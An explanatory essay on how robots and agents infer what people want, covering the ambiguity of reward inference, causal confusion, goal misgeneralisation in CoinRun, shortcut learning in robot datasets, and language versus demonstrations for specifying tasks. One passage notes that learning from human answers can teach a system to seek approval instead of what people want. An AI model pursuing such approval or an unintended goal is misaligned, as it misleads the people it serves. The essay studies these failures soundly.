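*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the teacher is rational apart from random slips. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and several combinations of reward function and planner fit the behaviour of the person with the red mug perfectly.

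| Reward | Planner | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive for mugs on the left shelf | Chooses the best action | The person wants the mug there |
| Negative for mugs on the left shelf | Chooses the worst action | The person wants it anywhere else and always fails |
| Zero | Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | The person wants nothing |
| 1 for each action the person takes | Chooses the highest immediate reward | The person wants to make exactly these movements |

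Watching the person in other kitchens doesn't help, because someone who always chooses the worst action for the opposite reward behaves the same everywhere.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest program that produces it. But reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. The last two explanations in the table are also short, because any program for a reward and planner already determines the behaviour, and it takes little extra code to turn that behaviour into "zero reward, and do this anyway". Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer, because it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. As evidence, they cite research showing that people from different cultures, and even the same person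 on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

The argument also depends on the programming language. A contrived language could encode the sensible explanation as a single 0, making it the shortest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which simple operations have short programs.

To escape the result, a designer has to assume something about people that doesn't come from observing their behaviour, such as that they usually succeed at simple tasks they attempt. Treating the teacher as noisily rational is one such assumption, though Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because people also make consistent mistakes. It is probably accurate enough for someone putting away mugs, but it is riskier for a robot that learns from people's habits. A person who leaves dirty dishes in the sink every night may like them there or may keep putting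 off the washing-up.

### The brake light

Behavioural cloning can learn the wrong reason for an action, even though it doesn't estimate a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking very well from the light. When the network drives, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If the dashboard were covered in the recordings, the network would have to learn to brake from seeing a pedestrian in front of the car.

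Experiments produced the same effect as this illustration. De Haan and colleagues trained networks to play simple video games and control simulated machines, with and without an indicator of the previous action. In the game Pong, the network with the indicator predicted the expert's actions better on recordings it hadn't seen, but scored worse when it played. They also cite another team's results from a realistic driving game, which compared a network that received the car's recent path with one that didn't.

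| | With the recent path | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Previous actions predict the next one well because people tend to continue what they are doing. If a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 50 steps, a policy that always repeats the driver's last action matches the driver 98% of the time. It fails only at the switches, which matter most but are so rare that they barely affect its score on recorded driving.

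The problem still affects how engineers design robots. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies act only on the current observation, partly because adding earlier observations often makes the policies perform worse. *BPP* instead gives the policy a few meaningful frames from the past. Learning a reward from people's comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned rewards depended on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

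### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward function is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal, and so would do more damage than an agent that had only lost its skill.

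In training, "reach the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" had all earned the same reward. To find out which goal the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. A single training run had thus produced two different wrong goals, with the agent's behavior matching "go right" and its reward estimates matching "go to the wall".

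Varying the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin, and more variation helped further. An agent that always ran right would still have collected the coin in at least 98% of levels, so even a small penalty for the wrong goal can redirect training if it is consistent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

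A little variety in the examples doesn't always work as well. In the maze version, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a block of squares in the top-right corner, and the agent kept favouring the corner until the block was quite large. The network in which Mini and colleagues found the channels that track cheese also favoured the corner. Placing the coin in the middle of a level clearly separates the two possible goals, but placing cheese two squares from the corner barely does, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner are nearly the same.

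### Shortcuts in robot policies

Large robot datasets leave similar gaps. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of over a million recordings, combines data from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers call this shortcut learning, because the policies rely on features that correlate with the right action in the data but aren't the reason it is right.

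Their theory measures how much the scenery reveals about the task. For two sets of recordings with no viewpoints or tasks in common, the measure is

4 / (C + 4),

where *C* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint completely determines the task. If each set has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in every combination, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33. The viewpoint then reveals which set a recording belongs to but not which of its four tasks the robot should do.

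Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model. They trained the model further on one object filmed from one camera position and another object filmed from a second position, then tested it with the camera positions swapped.

| Further training data | Shortcut score, from 0 (none) | Success on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects, each from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
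| Also a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Also computer-generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

The recordings of the third object showed that the viewpoint doesn't determine the task, even though they didn't include the missing combinations. Similarly, the green box, blue mug and red bowl showed which rule the teacher was following.

Adding variety to the examples can also reduce success. In a simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the policy could identify every task from the camera angle.

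Engineers can sometimes find the misleading demonstrations after the robot has failed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an arm that had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. White backgrounds were associated with horizontal pulls in the training data, so the arm often pulled horizontally against a white background even when a book was stacked on top, and dropped the upper book. It succeeded in 44% of trials. A method called Cupid estimated which demonstrations were causing the failures, and using those estimates to rebalance the data raised success to 84%. Another method wrongly identified the stacked book, which was present in the failures, as their cause.

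Recent policies rely on several kinds of shortcuts. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that policies go to objects from familiar training tasks even when the instruction names something else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the instruction triggers a familiar movement regardless of where the object is. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as unresolved even in policies with extensive earlier training. Besides more varied recordings, one possible remedy is to train the policy's internal features to depend more on the task than on appearance. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) takes this approach and reports smaller drops in performance when the camera, lighting or background changes.

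The improvement from 20% to 75% on a real arm is strong evidence that varied data helps, but someone first has to suspect that the policy is wrongly relying on the viewpoint.

### Keeping several hypotheses and asking

A tidying robot could keep every rule that fits the examples and ask a person when those rules conflict, as they do for a blue mug in front of a red bowl. If each yes-or-no answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, ten answers are enough to pick one rule from about a thousand.

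de Haan and colleagues built a version of this for imitation. Their network can act on any subset of its inputs, and each subset is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to. For a simulated hopping robot with 14 inputs, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, hypotheses. The software finds situations where these disagree most, asks the expert what to do there, and keeps the hypothesis that best predicts the answers.

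On a task in which a car has to get up a hill, software that tested its hypotheses by asking an expert needed only about 20 answers. DAgger, the method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in which the teacher corrects the policy's own runs, needed hundreds to do as well. On a task with a hopping robot, DAgger needed tens of thousands. Software that can't ask an expert can act on each hypothesis and compare the total rewards, which took tens of attempts.

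These gains come from simple simulations, and asking the expert questions didn't help on the video games. The method also needs inputs that each represent one thing. When the researchers mixed the car's inputs, its score after 20 answers was −165 instead of −140. Camera images are mixed in the same way, because no single pixel stands for the mug or its colour. The researchers used a second network to separate the images from the games into 30 to 50 numbers, but that would be harder in a cluttered kitchen.

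As with inverse reward design, the right rule has to be among the hypotheses. The person's answers can also lead the machine to learn what people will approve instead of what they want, the error described in the previous section.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin as it continued to learn, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. Such an agent can use the new levels as evidence that "go right" and "get the coin" are different goals, but it still needs some reason to prefer the coin.

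### Using language to mark what matters

A person can often rule out many hypotheses by mentioning what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, combine demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their robot arm carries a coffee mug to a person past a table and a laptop, and software describes the scene with 19 numbers for positions and orientations. A large language model reads the instruction and marks which of these numbers matter. Inverse reinforcement learning then estimates the reward with an added penalty:

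penalty = Σ |r(s with input j changed at random) − r(s)|, summed over the inputs *j* marked as irrelevant.

Suppose the demonstrations show a red mug being put on the left shelf. They fit both a reward for putting red things there and a reward for putting mugs there. An instruction like "sort by type of object" would show that colour is irrelevant. The software would then turn the mug blue, and training would penalise any change in the reward. The reward for red things would fall from 1 to 0, giving a penalty of 1. The reward for mugs would stay the same, so training would favour it.

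In simulation, the researchers used 242 preferences, each made up of likes and dislikes for things such as being near the laptop. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two motions. Their method performed up to 15% better than a simpler one that gave the instruction to the network as another input. The simpler method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. On a real arm, motions chosen with their method lost 44.8% less reward, relative to the best available motion, than motions chosen with the simpler method. With perfect marks in place of the language model's, the loss was 59.4% smaller.

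The instruction and the demonstration can also clarify each other. "Stay away" doesn't specify what to avoid, so the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. If the arm took a detour around the laptop, the person probably meant the laptop. The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

Nearly a quarter of its clarifications were therefore wrong, and a wrong mark can teach the robot to ignore something important. The penalty does less harm than deleting the input would, because strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it. When the researchers used the language model's marks to delete inputs, the learned rewards were poor, especially with many demonstrations. The method also requires someone to first divide the scene into meaningful quantities. If the 19 numbers had left out the laptop, the language model could not have marked it, however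 clearly the person had spoken.

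## Whether words specify robot tasks better than images and demonstrations

An instruction like "sort by type of object" can settle a question that three demonstrations leave open. Some researchers would go further and replace the image or demonstration with a sentence. Others think words are a poor way to instruct robots that handle objects. Both sides can cite experiments, but most of these compare robots that also differed in how much data of each kind they had trained on.

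### The case for words

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) prefer words to goal images, partly because a picture takes work to make and specifies details that don't matter. "Grasp any marker" covers every marker on a desk, but a goal image shows only one marker in the gripper. A picture of a final state also can't express "keep moving to the right". *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) also describes words as easier for people to use.

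Words also combine freely. Someone with names for 20 objects and 10 places can give 200 commands of the form "put X in Y", and words such as "not", "if" and "until" allow many more without any new nouns. "Leave the mug if it's full" has no single goal image, because the correct final scene depends on whether the mug is full. "Don't carry it over the laptop" rules out every route over the laptop in one instruction.

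A sentence can also refer to things the robot has never encountered. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test of RT-2, a 2023 model that Google made by training a language-and-image model to output robot actions. Researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", which it did. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, points out that Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the connection between her name and her face came from the internet.

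### The case against words

In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) argues that language leaves almost any physical task underspecified. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, which way the labels should face, or that the owner likes the jars pushed against one side of the fridge. Paxton thinks the ideal specification would be one demonstration on the same robot in a new setting, because it shows how the robot should move at every instant. People also learn manual skills from demonstrations, such as when they
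watch a YouTube video to fix a dryer instead of reading Wikipedia.

Showing works well for exact positions, as with the groceries, where it would be quicker than dictating the place of every jar in centimetres. The case for showing is weaker for other aspects of a task, such as speed. "Pour the water slowly" takes four words, while a picture of the full glass looks the same at any pouring speed. Demonstrations can also be ambiguous, since a recording of someone filling a fridge doesn't show whether the labels face outwards on purpose or by accident. Even a good video about fixing a dryer usually has someone explaining what matters.

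Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robots of the 1980s, has a different objection. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes his view that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. If he is right, clearer instructions would not fix most of a robot's failures.

### Tying a sentence to what the camera shows

Software can compare a goal image directly with the robot's camera images because they have the same form, although subtracting pixels is a bad way to do it. It can't directly compare a sentence such as "The mug is on the coaster" with a camera image, because the sentence is a string of characters and none of the 21,168 numbers in a small image is labelled "mug". Before a robot can act on the sentence, it needs a learned function that takes both the words and the images and estimates whether they match. Researchers call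 this connection between words and images grounding.

Nair and colleagues built such a function as a classifier. It takes a picture from the start of an attempt, the current picture and an instruction, and estimates the probability that the change between the pictures carries out the instruction. They trained it on 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm at a desk with drawers. The arm was still learning and often achieved nothing. Online workers watched the recordings and wrote commands describing what the arm did.

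The researchers trained a classifier to judge whether a description matched the first and last pictures of a recording. Positive examples paired the pictures with the recording's own description. Negative examples either used another recording's description or kept the right description and reversed the order of the pictures. An opening drawer seen backwards is a closing drawer, so a classifier that only recognised drawers would get the reversed examples wrong. With the classifier as its reward, a planner succeeded in an average of 66% of trials across five tasks. When the classifier was trained without the reversed examples, the average fell to 36%.

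Naming the drawer doesn't give the robot an environmental goal, because the classifier still judges only how the drawer looks.

Some grounding can happen before a robot is involved, because a language network can learn from text alone that "spin" and "turn" mean similar things, which helps a robot follow new wordings of a command. Nair and colleagues used a language network already trained on ordinary text and tested it in simulation on six familiar commands and on new wordings from nine volunteers, such as "spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". Success fell from 56% on the familiar commands to 46% on the new wordings. When the researchers trained the language part from scratch on robot data, success fell from 40% to 21%.

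### Comparisons from 2021 to 2024

The same simulation included a comparison of sentences and goal images. The training data were 50,000 recordings of an arm moving at random near a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. Planning with sentences worked about 30% better than with the best goal-image method. When the software compared images with the goal image pixel by pixel, the arm did about as well as one moving at random, because it matched its own pose in the goal image and ignored the objects.

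This result is weaker evidence for words than it seems. The planner given sentences used a scoring function trained on 50,000 labelled recordings, while the planners given goal images used fixed similarity measures with no training on the task. A learned distance might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that a trained scoring function beats an untrained one, but it is unclear how much the words added.

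It is more common to have many goal images and few instructions, because every recording contains goal images but somebody has to write the instructions. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) used 54,000 recordings of a small arm in toy kitchens, of which only 7,000 came with an instruction. A policy trained by imitation on those 7,000, with the instructions as its only goals, failed on all 15 test instructions.

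Their solution, called GRIF, gives sentences and pictures a shared code. One network turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a pair of pictures, from the start and end of a recording. The pair matters because instructions usually describe a change. "Move the pan to the left" doesn't describe everything in the final picture, only how it differs from the first. For each instruction, training reduces

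loss = −log [ e^(C⁺/τ) / (e^(C⁺/τ) + Σ e^(C⁻/τ)) ].

C⁺ is the similarity between the instruction's code and the code for the change it describes. Each C⁻ is the similarity between the instruction's code and the code for the change in another recording. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose there is one wrong candidate, τ is 0.1, and the similarities are 0.6 for the right change and 0.4 for the wrong one. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

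When the wrong candidates came from anywhere in the data, the networks often matched instructions to kitchens rather than tasks. Myers and colleagues therefore chose up to half of them from the same scene, where only the task distinguished the candidates.

They then trained a single policy to act on these codes. It learned from sentences where they existed and from pictures in all 54,000 recordings. Because the two kinds of code agree, sentences could also prompt movements the policy had learned with pictures. For "put the bell pepper in the pan", GRIF succeeded in eight of ten trials. A policy trained on both kinds of goal, but without aligned codes, succeeded in one.

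Removing parts of the system separated two causes of failure. Without the 47,000 recordings that had no sentences, success dropped sharply, mainly because the arm handled objects badly rather than because it misunderstood the task. When sentences were aligned with the final picture alone, instead of with the change between the first and final pictures, the robot failed almost completely. According to He and Myers, a policy trained on goal pictures from the whole dataset handled objects reliably. The sentence-only policy had learned from 13% of the recordings, so its score of zero mostly reflects limited training and is weak evidence against using sentences.

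Octo, the policy that V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed, accepts goals as images or language commands, and its developers reported in 2024 that it performed better with images. An image contains more detail about the desired result. But a model that can learn to use images from any recording, and language only from annotated recordings, would probably perform better with images even without that advantage. A fair test would train one network equally on both.

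### Turning the words into pictures

π0.7 avoids having to choose, because its software can make the goal images from the words. When it works without a human coach, the process runs in a loop:

1. A language network reads the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and chooses the next step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image-generating model takes that step and the current camera views. It produces a picture of how each view should look once the step is complete, including where the gripper should hold the handle.
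3. The policy takes the current views, the generated pictures and the text, and outputs 50 small movements. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the policy runs again.
4. The software makes new pictures when the step changes or after four seconds, whichever comes first.

A set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

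Ai and colleagues call the image generator a world model. It began as BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter network already trained to understand, create and edit images. They trained it further on robot recordings and first-person videos filmed by people. Annotators had divided these recordings into short labelled segments, and the generator was trained to produce a segment's last frame from its label and another frame in the segment.

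Ai and colleagues trained the policy with a mixture of real and generated future frames, so that flaws in the generated ones wouldn't confuse it later. They included these frames in only a quarter of the examples, because knowing the near future makes choosing a movement much easier and the policy also had to learn to work without them.

They could therefore run the same model with and without the generated pictures.

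| Test | Words alone | With generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" | Better than earlier models | Better still |
| Moving food from microwave to fridge, when the training data only showed the reverse | Not enough to do it reliably | Pictures were critical for success |
| Folding shirts on a type of robot with no folding data | Succeeded | Significantly better |
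| Using an air fryer or toaster with a person naming each step | Much better than earlier models | Better still |
| Short new tasks, such as wiping headphones | Good | About the same |

The robot with pictures succeeded in 80% of shirt-folding trials. Ten expert operators, who controlled the same robot remotely and had never folded a shirt with it, succeeded in 80.6%.

The images in these results contain no new information about what the person wants, because the generator made them from the same words that the policy received. The generator adds knowledge from its own training, such as how a shirt looks halfway through a fold or which of several plates is largest. The comparison therefore shows that π0.7 interprets a sentence better with the generator's help. It doesn't test whether a person can specify a task better with a picture than with a sentence, because nobody supplied a picture.

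Images help most when the task goes against a habit learned from the training data, as with the food in the microwave. The policy had learned a strong habit for scenes with a fridge and a microwave, which the sentence alone didn't reliably override but a picture of the food in the fridge did. On another reversed task, putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish bin, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which tended to repeat the behavior in their training data.

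Ai and colleagues also added labels to the text used in training, giving each recording's length, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. A person can then ask for a fast run of quality 5 without mistakes. When the robot was learning to fold laundry, adding slower and clumsier recordings could make it worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving. So words and numbers can specify some of how to do a task, if someone has labelled the recordings in the same terms. Ai and colleagues still think that some things, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words.

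People can also use speech to teach a robot a new task made up of familiar movements. Asking π0.7 to cook a sweet potato didn't work, because the task has many stages and can take five minutes. But a person could coach it through the stages with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato", without having to steer the arm. The researchers then trained the language network on recordings of this coaching. Across five tasks, the robot did about as well on its own as it had with coaching.

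### What people leave unsaid

Coaching works because the person names every step, but people don't usually give instructions that way. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 students videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks. They asked the students how they would ask another person to do the same thing, and collected 750 instructions.

Xu and Wu measure what an instruction leaves out by dividing each task into events and each event into an action, an object and a destination. Putting a banana and an apple into a bowl takes two events, so it has six components. "Put the fruit in the bowl" covers all six, but the listener has to look at the scene to work out which objects are fruit, so only four (67%) are explicit. The instruction also describes the two events as one, which gives it a decomposition score of one half.

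| | Tasks with one event | Tasks with three or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Components mentioned in any form | 95% | 74% |
| Components named explicitly | 89% | 27% |
| Events described separately | 100% | 21% |

As tasks grew, people mostly relied on the listener to fill in the steps, especially when a simple rule covered everything, such as putting all the black objects in a bin. Xu and Wu had the students address an imaginary person because people who think they are talking to a robot may be unnaturally explicit. The figures therefore describe how people would like to talk to robots, but someone whose robot kept failing would probably learn to say more.

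Xu and Wu then tested how much each kind of omission hurts the robots' performance. They ran three robot models on 120 simulated tasks, with ten trials for each wording. They used software to generate the test instructions, following the patterns in the students' sentences. In a separate check, people asked to pick the human-written sentence from a pair were right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing.

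"Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" is a full instruction. "Put the yellow fruit in the container" requires the listener to identify the objects by sight. "The banana should be in the bowl" gives the outcome without the action, and "I want to clear the table" gives only the intention. These results are for π0.5, the best of the three models, when the instructions still mentioned each event separately.

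| Instruction | Success | Loss, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything explicit | 38.0% | – |
| Objects and places described by how they look or where they are | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| Outcome instead of action | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Objects and places left out | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| Intention instead of action | 22.8% | 15.2 |
| Intention, with objects and places left out | 18.8% | 19.3 |

The models' performance dropped only a little when they had to find "the yellow fruit", the kind of problem that training on captioned images prepares them for. It dropped far more when they had to work out what the person wanted.

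The models also did worse when an instruction combined several events, as people do to save words. On tasks with several events, π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time with a clause for each event and 13.1% with a single collective description, although that description was available for only 50 of the 56 tasks. Across the three models, Xu and Wu estimate a loss of 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points for every event that the instruction doesn't mention separately. "Put the black things in the bin", said about three objects, leaves two events without a separate mention and would lower the success rate by about 10 points. The estimated loss for a component that only requires looking is smaller, at 1.0 to 1.6 points.

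However, the first row of the table partly supports Brooks. Even with every action, object and destination spelled out, π0.5 failed 62% of the time, much more than any of the losses in the rows below. To find part of the cause, Xu and Wu kept the words the same and changed how the robot received them. When they gave the commands one at a time instead of all at once, the success rate of π0-FAST, another of the models, on tasks with several events rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Moving the arm back to its starting position between commands added another 11.8 percentage points for π0.5. The arm's position isn't part of the request, so better wording wouldn't have fixed this problem.

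Giving commands one at a time also requires detecting when each step is complete. In the experiment, the simulator did this and then sent the next command. At home, a person would have to stand there and do it, as π0.7's coaches did, or the robot would have to recognise when it had finished each step.

The last row of the table also suggests that the scene reveals much of the task. An instruction that named none of the required actions, objects or places still led to half as many successes as a complete one. LangForce found something similar when it hid the instructions during training. LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot tests from 2025, adds evidence that models can largely ignore their instructions. A poor result with such a model shows little about how well words specify a task, because the words barely affected what the robot did.

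### Choosing a familiar task and showing a new one

Comparisons between sentences and demonstrations seem to conflict. HOST did far better when given a human video than the best model given only a written instruction. But Patel and colleagues trained a robot on three ways to fold a sweater, and it chose the right fold more reliably from words than from a demonstration.

HOST's tasks required skills that were missing from its training. A sentence can name such a skill but gives the robot little help with the movements, which a video shows. In the sweater experiment, the robot could already do all three folds and only had to pick one. A short phrase is enough for that, and its meaning doesn't depend on how the sweater is lying. So demonstrations are probably better for specifying new movements, and words for choosing among movements the robot can already make.

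How well a robot follows words or demonstrations also depends on its training. The sweater robot had probably practised too few tasks to learn to rely on its demonstrations. Paxton notes that large language models pick up the ability to follow examples in text by themselves, but engineers usually have to train robot models to follow a video. A robot trained on a million captioned pictures and few paired demonstrations will follow words better than demonstrations, whichever specifies the task better in principle.

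Robot models can follow video prompts without being built on a language model. TecnoAndroid's *Generalist AI, i robot imparano guardando video e improvvisano* reports that Generalist AI built its models from scratch. In one demonstration, a robot watched a short film of someone unzipping a purse and taking out banknotes, then did the same with a different purse. When its grip failed, it switched to its other gripper. Another robot was supposed to sweep a block into a container with a dustpan and broom. After someone took away the broom, it swept with the dustpan.

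That robot seems to have pursued the result and not just copied the movements, though these are a company's own examples and it is hard to know how typical they are. They also show that a video can omit constraints. If the owner had wanted the block swept only with the broom, to protect the floor, the robot's improvisation would have been a mistake that the instruction "only use the broom" would have prevented.

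### What words remove and what they leave

A sentence removes the work of making a goal picture and the difficulty of stating limits and conditions.

Training the language model can address other difficulties. Following an instruction still requires knowing that a nozzle can be a faucet, which photograph shows Taylor Swift, or what "clear the table" involves, but that knowledge can come from text and pictures on the internet. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022 that used a language model in this way. For a spill, the model could determine that the robot should first fetch a rag, and that a placemat wouldn't work. Adding a similar model that divides a request into steps would probably recover some of the losses that Xu and Wu measured. That model would still have to infer which steps the person had in mind,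 and its training data wouldn't include where a particular owner keeps the milk.

Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose exact gripper positions. Earlier general models gave only high-level instructions and left the movements to other software. Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models. It can also take a picture as its goal. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy an image of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its fifth attempt was remarkably good.

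Astra weakens Brooks's claim, since a model trained largely on text is useful for placing a gripper. But it stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is too slow for most tasks. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, at Princeton, doubts that such models will take over robotics, because they react too slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on board a robot.

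Contact with objects remains hard to specify in any form. "Press the plunger" doesn't specify how hard to press, and neither does a video of someone pressing it. π0.7 can still press the plunger of a French press when told to, although Ai and colleagues never deliberately collected data for that task. The instruction only had to select the action, because the robot had learned how to perform it from recordings of other tasks.
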